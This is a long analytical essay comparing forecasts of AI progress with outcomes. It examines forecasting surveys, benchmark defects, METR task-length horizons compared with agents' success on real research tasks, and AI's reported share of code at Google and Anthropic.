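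The superforecasters did poorly on AI, but across all 38 questions the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The superforecasters' more accurate forecasts on climate technology probably helped to narrow the gap. The experts had expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, but this made them more accurate only in AI.

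Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have placed them at the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants were less accurate than the no-change baseline and trend extrapolation. This comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about things that change far more slowly than AI, so it doesn't prove that trend extrapolation beats experts at forecasting AI.

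Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between the 50th and 84th percentiles of forecasters. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median didn't correct the AI forecasts, because most people had erred in the same direction.

Metaculus reports that, across all its AI questions, both of its combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. One of the two gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result further from 50%, because a simple average is too cautious. Metaculus was responding to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were close to chance, which it says is true only for a small selection of questions. Its better result doesn't really conflict with the tournament's, because Metaculus graded pooled forecasts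 that people could keep updating, while the tournament's losing entrants were individuals whose answers were fixed in 2022.

Crowds sometimes expect too much from AI. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022) collected forecasts of the best score on the harder part of QuALITY by January 2025. The crowd's median was 80.6 and its middle half ran from 71.4 to 89.3, but the best score was 69.7. Only 36 people took part. Few companies may also still have been publishing results on such an old test, in which case the best published score would have stayed the same while the models improved.

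### The AI Digest survey on 2025

By late 2024 people had seen models reach high scores on MATH and MMLU, and the next large survey produced much better forecasts. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked readers of the AI Digest to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. After removing unusable entries, they had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. They also asked about risk ratings, company revenue and public concern.

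People could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and Epoch AI later counted how many of these contained the outcome:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
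| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 0 is the score of each problem's starting code and 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution, so a score can exceed 1. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 40 for the no-change baseline. The trend curves that Pimpale and colleagues fitted came slightly closer to the outcome than the survey's median on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Two benchmarks are too few to show which method is better, but the two methods ranked in the same order in the tournament.

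Overall, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. However, the 684 intervals concern only five outcomes, and all the intervals for one benchmark are graded against the same score. If the Cybench score had been 65%, coverage there would probably have been much higher, even though the forecasts would have been the same. Fewer than 40% of those who answered a question gave a usable interval for it, and they may well have been the more careful respondents. Still, the intervals show no sign of the severe overconfidence that is common when people state ranges.

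Wrong starting figures seem to explain part of the two misses that Epoch AI discusses most. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Going from 35% to the median forecast of 62% triples the odds of solving a problem. Tripling the odds from 45% gives about 71%, so the outdated figure could account for nine of the 20 points by which the median was too low.

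The forecasters' written explanations suggest where the rest came from. A few dozen people gave reasons, and some of them mentioned how hard the tasks were without estimating a rate of progress from it. This was understandable because the fastest human teams had taken anywhere from two minutes to 25 hours on a Cybench task. Others had expected companies not to publish strong results, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of 39 tasks, and the forecasts were judged against that result.

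On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasts were too high. Respondents argued that reasoning models suit programming tasks, that companies train specifically for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers all three arguments broadly right. But some respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3 in December 2024. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept that figure, because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem and the rules allowed one. The best admissible score that December was 62%. Going from 71.7% to 88% nearly triples the odds of solving a problem. The same growth in odds from 62% gives about 83%, only two points above the outcome. The higher starting point can't fully explain the error, though, since other respondents had started from 55%.

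The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but a good deal of that was luck. When the survey opened, the best models solved 2% of the problems. OpenAI then announced o3, with a reported score of 24%. The median among people who had already answered was below 24%, so their forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low before the year began. People who answered after the announcement overreacted slightly. Epoch AI puts their median about 10% too high, which would be 45% if that means a proportion or 51% if it means percentage points. The 40% in the table combines the two groups, and this combined median would have missed if more or fewer people had answered in the first weeks. The split may also explain why nearly a quarter of the intervals did not contain the outcome, even though the median was so close.

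The reviewer at Epoch AI also overestimated the score, expecting in May 2025 that it would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. Roughly a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so even 75% seemed a reasonable forecast. Those levels turned out to be a poor guide to what models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes reach the right answer by an informal argument, without the mathematics that the problem is supposed to require.

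The respondents who did best overall did not always do best on benchmarks. Cotra, who came third overall, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 made her forecast too low. She had entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. Her impression was that she had underestimated benchmark scores in earlier years, but she had never written those forecasts down.

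### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP. Panellists and a sample of the public answer a new set of questions each month. The experts come from a wider range of fields than the AI Digest's readers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a wave of questions on science from August and September 2025. The respondents were 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

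Todd (2026), a member of the panel, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the panel was much too cautious about FrontierMath. He forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, more than six months after the AI Digest survey closed, so most panellists had more information than the survey's respondents. They were also forecasting for a date a year later, yet gave a lower number than the survey's median of 40% for 2025. The survey had attracted people who expected fast progress, and progress on this benchmark was fast.

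Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters, however, had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

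A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the relevant set has only 15 problems, so a miss of a few problems looks huge as a percentage. When the panel was answering, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The median forecast of 14% corresponds to two problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so in a sense the experts were wrong by three.

Luck also matters more with small sets, because the question resolves to the best score anyone achieves and the problems change every quarter. A model that can solve 20% of all problems of this type has about a 16% chance of solving five or more in a set of 15. If four such models each try two sets, and the results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them solves five or more in a set. The question could therefore resolve at 33% or higher even if a forecaster was exactly right about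 the models' ability.

Todd gives a different outcome, 53% by the end of 2025. That would be eight problems on a set of 15, so it may come from another quarter's set or from a later test. The 33% is safer to use because the Forecasting Research Institute names both the model and the set. Both figures are higher than Todd's own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 and the experts' forecast of 14%.

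### Forecasts for 2026

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a successor to the AI Digest survey. The new survey's questions run until 31 December 2026, so it has no final score yet. Some early evidence suggests that forecasters are again underestimating progress in mathematics.

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a prediction market on one of the survey's questions. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes its contents as research-level problems that can take a specialist several days. In May 2026, traders gave a 57% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 60% and 80%, and a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more. By October, Todd was writing that FrontierMath had saturated. If the best score does end the year at 90% or more, the traders' log loss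 will be 4.6 bits, worse than the 3 bits from giving each of the market's eight ranges equal probability.

Cotra's forecast was closer, but probably also too low. In January 2026 she predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the best score on the three easier tiers would be about 80% by the end of the year. She extended Epoch AI's capabilities index at its recent rate, which implied about 85%, then lowered that figure slightly because progress tends to slow near the top of a scale. If the 94% that Todd reports applies to those tiers, the best score was already 14 points above her forecast with three months left in the year.

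She had also listed some tasks that she thought AI would probably not manage in 2026, including writing a paper from scratch that a leading mathematics journal could publish. By the middle of the year she thought this forecast had clearly failed, but when she looked into it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case less clear. Benchmark forecasts are easier to judge because the result is a number, although that number may need some work before anyone can trust it.

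### When the benchmark is at fault

A defective benchmark can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose that a share *e* of the problems have faulty answers or tests, so that every correct solution is marked wrong, and that a system solves a share *s* of the sound ones. The published score will be

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,s$$

Estimates cited by Epoch AI put the share of faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10%. If the share is 10%, a forecaster who expected AI to solve 88% of the sound problems should have predicted a score of 79%. If she predicted 88% instead, she missed the actual score of 81% by seven points, even though AI solved 90% of the sound problems, only two points more than she expected. She should have allowed for the faults because she was asked to predict the published score, but most of her error came from misjudging the test rather than AI.

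Epoch AI's reviewer doubts that faults held the score down to 80%. Together, the models Epoch AI had run solved 87% of the problems, about six points more than the best single score. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

Errors in a benchmark can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was, and FrontierMath may be an example. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The full set now has 338 problems. In the extreme case where every error had made a correct answer count as wrong, the highest possible score in 2025 would have been 58%, and the 40.7% that settled the AI Digest question would mean that AI had solved 70% of the sound problems. The real effect must have been smaller, since many of the errors presumably left the answer unchanged. But the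 2025 score would probably have been higher on a corrected test, and the survey's median forecast would then have been too low. The rise from 40% to 94% in nine months therefore reflects both better models and a better test.

Scores can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported the 24% score for o3 that moved so many FrontierMath forecasts. When Epoch AI ran the model, the highest score was about 18.7%, and Epoch AI's results decided the question. A respondent who relied on OpenAI's figure therefore started about five points too high.

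OSWorld changed during the forecast period. Its maintainers replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten the instructions for another tenth. About a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so they can become easier or harder without anyone editing them. Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6, months after the prediction. The coverage figure for OSWorld may still reflect the earlier number. The students who first tried the benchmark completed 72.4% of it, so the correction also raised AI's recorded score from below theirs to just above it.

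The forecast of 1.1 for RE-Bench was good, but the outcome is also too uncertain to say that the forecast was off by only 0.03. Binksmith and colleagues had asked about all seven problems, but the score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. If it had scored 0.8 on each of the other two, its average would have been 1.04. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, though, and either might have done better.

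Questions about official ratings have the same weakness. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report a higher level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models by the end of 2025, and the median forecast was 30%. OpenAI replaced the framework that defined the levels in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would have to mark the question ambiguous. Epoch AI later counted it as "yes" because GPT-5.2 appeared to meet the old definition. The median forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the answer is "yes" and can't be scored if the question is ambiguous.

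Question writers can prepare for such changes. Under the Manifold market's rules, if Epoch AI releases an updated Tier 4 of comparable difficulty, the updated set will decide the outcome. Traders therefore had to forecast possible repairs to the test as well as AI progress. Metaculus annulled the question on the best Tier 4 score before September 2026 in its *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, so forecasts on that question will not be scored.

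## Does the trend in task length predict what agents can do in real work?

METR expresses its time horizon in hours of human work, and those hours come from a particular set of tasks and a particular group of people. A forecast such as "Agents will finish a day's work by 2027" is therefore easy to misread as a claim about jobs.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR needs tasks of very different lengths. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original mix. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The longest were RE-Bench's machine-learning problems, on which an expert has eight hours to make progress. Most of the tasks in between came from HCAST, a collection of software and research tasks.

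People attempt the tasks while METR times them, and the time a person needs becomes the length of the task. METR then measures how often each AI model succeeds at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/β.

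Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model and release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |

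For Opus 4.5, β is about 0.77, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.7. The curve predicts a 50% chance of success at the model's horizon of 4.9 hours, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in that time. At eight hours, the predicted chance is 41%. These hours measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works.

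The horizon is much shorter when agents must be more reliable. *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues that a higher reliability standard can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. The curve for Opus 4.5 reaches 99% success only for tasks of less than a minute. That figure is a long extrapolation, because a single faulty task or broken tool can decide whether a model scores 99%. But a user who can't check the work needs a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%.

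The two horizons can also grow at different speeds. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. The intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance. A comment on the February 2026 post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says the two had historically moved together.

The times that humans took on METR's tasks also have problems. *Where's my ten minute AGI* says that METR's payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so that they could move on to tasks that paid better. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR drew its testers from a very small and biased sample of its peers. If these people were slower than typical professionals, every horizon is too long. But an error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor wouldn't change the doubling time.

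### How the start date changes the forecast

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 320 minutes. The doubling time depended on where the fitted data began:

| Start of the fitted data | Doubling time | Forecast for a year after Opus 4.5 |
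|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

Each forecast is 320 minutes multiplied by 2 to the power 365/*D*, where *D* is the doubling time in days. All three doubling times come from the same measurements, yet the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest.

METR's later correction of an error in its model mattered little by comparison. The correction, made in March 2026, lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to about 294, which changes the three forecasts to 18, 34 and 85 hours. Even a 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

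In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how she chose between these rates when she forecast, on 14 January, what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. She couldn't tell whether the faster recent growth would last, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

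*METR time horizons now 10x/year* put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

### Measurements near the limit of the test

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain. Its interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, or three and a half doublings, which is 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra gives three reasons for the uncertainty: METR has few very long tasks, it has often guessed how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it, and the newest models succeed at nearly everything in the task set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also calls the enlarged set "nearly saturated".

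Saturation matters because the horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% success. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that crossing point lies beyond the data, and its estimated position depends on the results of a handful of tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded in spring 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

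Some critics had found the data sparse even for shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in the original set, so each one makes up about 7 percentage points of a model's score in that range. Most are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and companies train models specifically for both. Models could therefore improve faster on these tasks than on software work in general.

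On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", but warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Five and a half months after Opus 4.5, the three doubling times imply horizons of about 9.5, 13 and 19 hours, so only the fastest gives a horizon above 16 hours. Both measurements are uncertain, so this is a weak test of the forecasts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR sometimes measures a model long after its release or skips it, so its chart can lag behind the best available systems.

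In METR's major update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

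If a working week means 40 hours, the fastest of METR's January rates came closest. OpenAI released Astra about nine and a half months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, by which time the three rates imply about 14, 24 and 49 hours. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown that the February post predicted had not yet appeared. Faisal got these figures second-hand and the tasks had changed, so they are better evidence for the faster trend than for any exact number of hours. Cotra's median of 24 hours was probably too low, but 40 hours would be at her 80th percentile.

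### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was more cautious than Cotra. In the institute's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours.

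Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the rest of the year requires a doubling time of about 216 days, which is slower than all three of METR's rates. Those rates would have given about 3.7, 5.8 and 11 hours.

METR published its result for Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so nearly all the growth that the median expert expected by December had happened by early May. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought his forecast was on track. It is close to what METR's middle rate would have given.

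The panel's longer-range answers look too cautious as well. The median expert predicted that AI would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to 8 hours takes less than one and a half doublings, so even at one doubling every 196.5 days, AI would get there in early 2027. The experts will be right only if growth on METR's tasks slows sharply, and the November update showed no sign of that.

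### The case that real tasks are much harder

A forecast can be right about METR's tasks and still be a poor guide to ordinary work. Witkin quotes METR's list of the differences. A program can score all of METR's tasks, which limits how open-ended they can be. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Understanding AI adds that in a workplace, goals change during a project, one task depends on another, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

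In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared agents' performance on METR's test with their performance on work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google had both published data on how often agents succeed at tasks set by the companies' own researchers. From this, Naam calculated that agents were 80% successful on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR had not published horizons for current models at the time, so he estimated them using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. These estimates were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied.

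OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. Its November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents succeeded on their own at 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

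These rates can be compared without the capabilities index. Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR tasks about three hours long. Agents succeeded 46% of the time on OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, even though OpenAI measured this several months later and had newer models. Naam is clearly right that METR's tasks are easier for AI than research tasks of the same stated length, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

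### Whose hours are they?

Much of the gap may come from whose time is used to measure a task. METR bases task length on how long a generally skilled programmer takes. Someone who already knows the field or code base can be much faster, up to tenfold by Naam's estimate. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the company's systems well, a task that METR would call ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Dividing by ten would reduce Naam's ratios from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

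That is the largest correction the evidence allows, since ten is a maximum. The correction also wouldn't make METR's hours more useful to a manager. If she reads "16 hours" as two days of work by her own experienced staff, she'll expect far too much, because her staff would have done the task faster.

The METR side of Naam's comparison is uncertain too. He puts METR's 80% horizon at 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, or nearly nine hours. The longest that METR had published before November was 3 hours and 6 minutes, for Mythos Preview, about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's. Those ratios are probably too low because Mythos Preview was an older model, but the extra factor of two or three in Naam's figures comes from his rule of thumb rather than a test.

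### Why 80% is a fragile standard

Researchers sometimes give an agent a vague request, or one that nobody could fulfil. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on much shorter tasks.

OpenAI's November figures give a rough idea of how much shorter. The midpoints of its two ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates in each month gives:

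| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

If one task in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to score 80% overall. On the October curve, it reaches 89% only on tasks about a third as long as those where it reaches 80%, so the impossible tasks cut the measured 80% horizon by about two thirds. They cut the 50% horizon by less than 30%. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, and he says the remaining uncertainty barely affects his conclusions. But that uncertainty matters more for the 80% horizon than for any other part of his comparison.

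The table also bears on his claim that the gap is widening. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while their 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months. Both horizons are calculated from the same four percentages, but the 80% horizon lies far below either range of task lengths, so small changes in those percentages move it a lot. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and its doubling time would be six months instead of 19. The 50% horizon would rise by only eight minutes.

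Naam could use OpenAI's results for other task lengths, which should give a better estimate of the 80% horizon than two ranges can. But he relies on a change over only four months. METR's 80% horizon barely changed between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, then more than doubled with Mythos Preview.

### What OpenAI counts as a success

For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers had given them, and estimated how long a person would have needed. This wasn't a controlled test, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed at most of those, the true success rates were lower than the published ones.

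The two posts also differ in how they describe human help. In September, OpenAI said that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, it described agents completing tasks "on their own". A task that counted as a success under the first description could fail under the second, so joining the two sets of figures would give a false trend. Comparing March with October is safer because both values come from the November post.

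Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably keep some that they expect an agent to get wrong. This makes agents look better than they would on a random sample. But OpenAI says researchers have been delegating longer and more high-level tasks as agents improve. If the tasks within each range are also getting harder, the success rates understate how much agents have improved. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, though they are further from real work.

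Agents' success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which a single horizon doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports August to October rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task lengths may differ between these categories, which could explain some of the variation. Even so, the 35% is a better starting point than any figure in hours for judging whether an agent can launch a training run.

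### What METR and AI Futures say about the gap

METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. In a 5 November report on Anthropic, METR warned that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Its update later that month included work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed these more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Naam himself credits METR with understanding the gap and working to close it.

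He also acknowledges that AI 2027 said benchmark times could differ greatly from real ones. Users of AI Futures' later model can allow for this by raising the horizon required for an Automated Coder. Multiplying it by 33 adds five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. A gap of this size therefore delays the forecast by less than two years, unless the horizon also grows more slowly in real work. Naam's claim about growth is the part of his argument that matters most for AI Futures, but it has the weakest evidence.

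AI Futures has moved in the opposite direction from Naam, shortening its timelines after METR's report on Anthropic, according to the blogger Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group made this change before Naam published his essay, so it wasn't a response to his argument.

The next year should show more clearly which trend in real work to use. If OpenAI's 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will be nearly 12 hours in October 2027. If its 80% horizon keeps growing as slowly as the two ranges suggest, it will be under half an hour then. METR's reported rate would take its own 50% horizon from one working week to about ten working weeks over the same period. For planning research work like OpenAI's, 12 hours is a better starting point than ten weeks, provided that somebody checks the results, which is necessary because an agent with a 12-hour horizon would still fail at half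 of 12-hour tasks.

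## Has AI come to write as much code as was predicted?

Most people who have forecast the share of code that AI will write didn't say how they would measure code or what total they would measure it against. This makes their forecasts harder to check, even though, unlike forecasts about task length, they don't require an estimate of how long a person would have needed.

### What the percentage measures

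A forecast that AI will write 90% of code can be correct whether the total amount of code grows tenfold or stays the same. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day. If she keeps doing so and an agent adds another 900, AI writes 90% of the lines and the total is ten times larger. If she instead hands most of her work to the agent, so that she writes 10 lines a day and it writes 90, AI's share is still 90% but the total is unchanged. The share doesn't measure whether development gets any faster, either.

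If AI writes a share *s* of the lines, it writes *s*/(1−*s*) lines for each human-written line: 1 at 50%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% therefore takes more than twice as much AI code per human-written line.

The choice of unit also matters. Suppose the programmer keeps only 300 of the agent's 900 lines and merges them, along with her own 100, into the code base she shares with her colleagues. Her day's work could then give four different shares:

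| Unit | Programmer | Agent | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines drafted | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Lines merged | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| Commits | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Pull requests | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Commits are an especially imprecise unit of output because agents save their work at different intervals. The December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which counts agents' visible work on the code-hosting site GitHub, reports an average of 3.3 commits per pull request for the agent Devin and 2.2 for GitHub's own Copilot agent. For the same number of pull requests, Devin would get credit for about 50% more commits.

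AI's share of code also depends on whose code is counted, and a high share across a whole company can come from a few heavy users. If ten programmers each write 100 lines a day, and one of them has an agent that adds 900, AI writes 47% of the group's code even though nine of the ten don't use it.

Some code arguably shouldn't count. AI companies have their models write enormous amounts of code during training that nobody intends to use as software. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* excludes that code, along with artificial training data and probably one-off scripts that nobody merges. It includes code that people wouldn't have bothered to write without AI, provided it is the kind of thing they might have written. These rules are sensible, but they are only one writer's, and a company that counted every script could report a much higher number.

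### What Google and Anthropic have reported

Of the companies, Google has the clearest series of figures. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by* that Google put the AI share of its code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in spring 2026. The ratio of AI-written code to other code therefore tripled in about a year, then tripled again in roughly half a year. Another tripling would bring the AI share to 90%. These figures cover only new code, not all the software Google runs, much of which is years old.

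Anthropic has given more figures, and they agree less well:

| Date | AI share | What it covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic, in writing |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Whole company | A spokesperson |
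| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | "Our code" | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code |
| Spring 2026 | "90%-plus" | Anthropic's code | Krishna Rao, finance chief |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code | Anthropic, in writing |

The two written figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They are the best available because they are explicitly for merged code, although they are still Anthropic's own count. Rao's figure may also be right, since "over 80%" doesn't exclude 91%, but a company that had passed 90% would probably have written "over 90%".

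The gap in January is easier to explain. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*, took Cherny's "pretty much 100%" to cover the whole company. Cherny's post began with the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so he may have meant only their code. Even then he was rounding up, because Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code.

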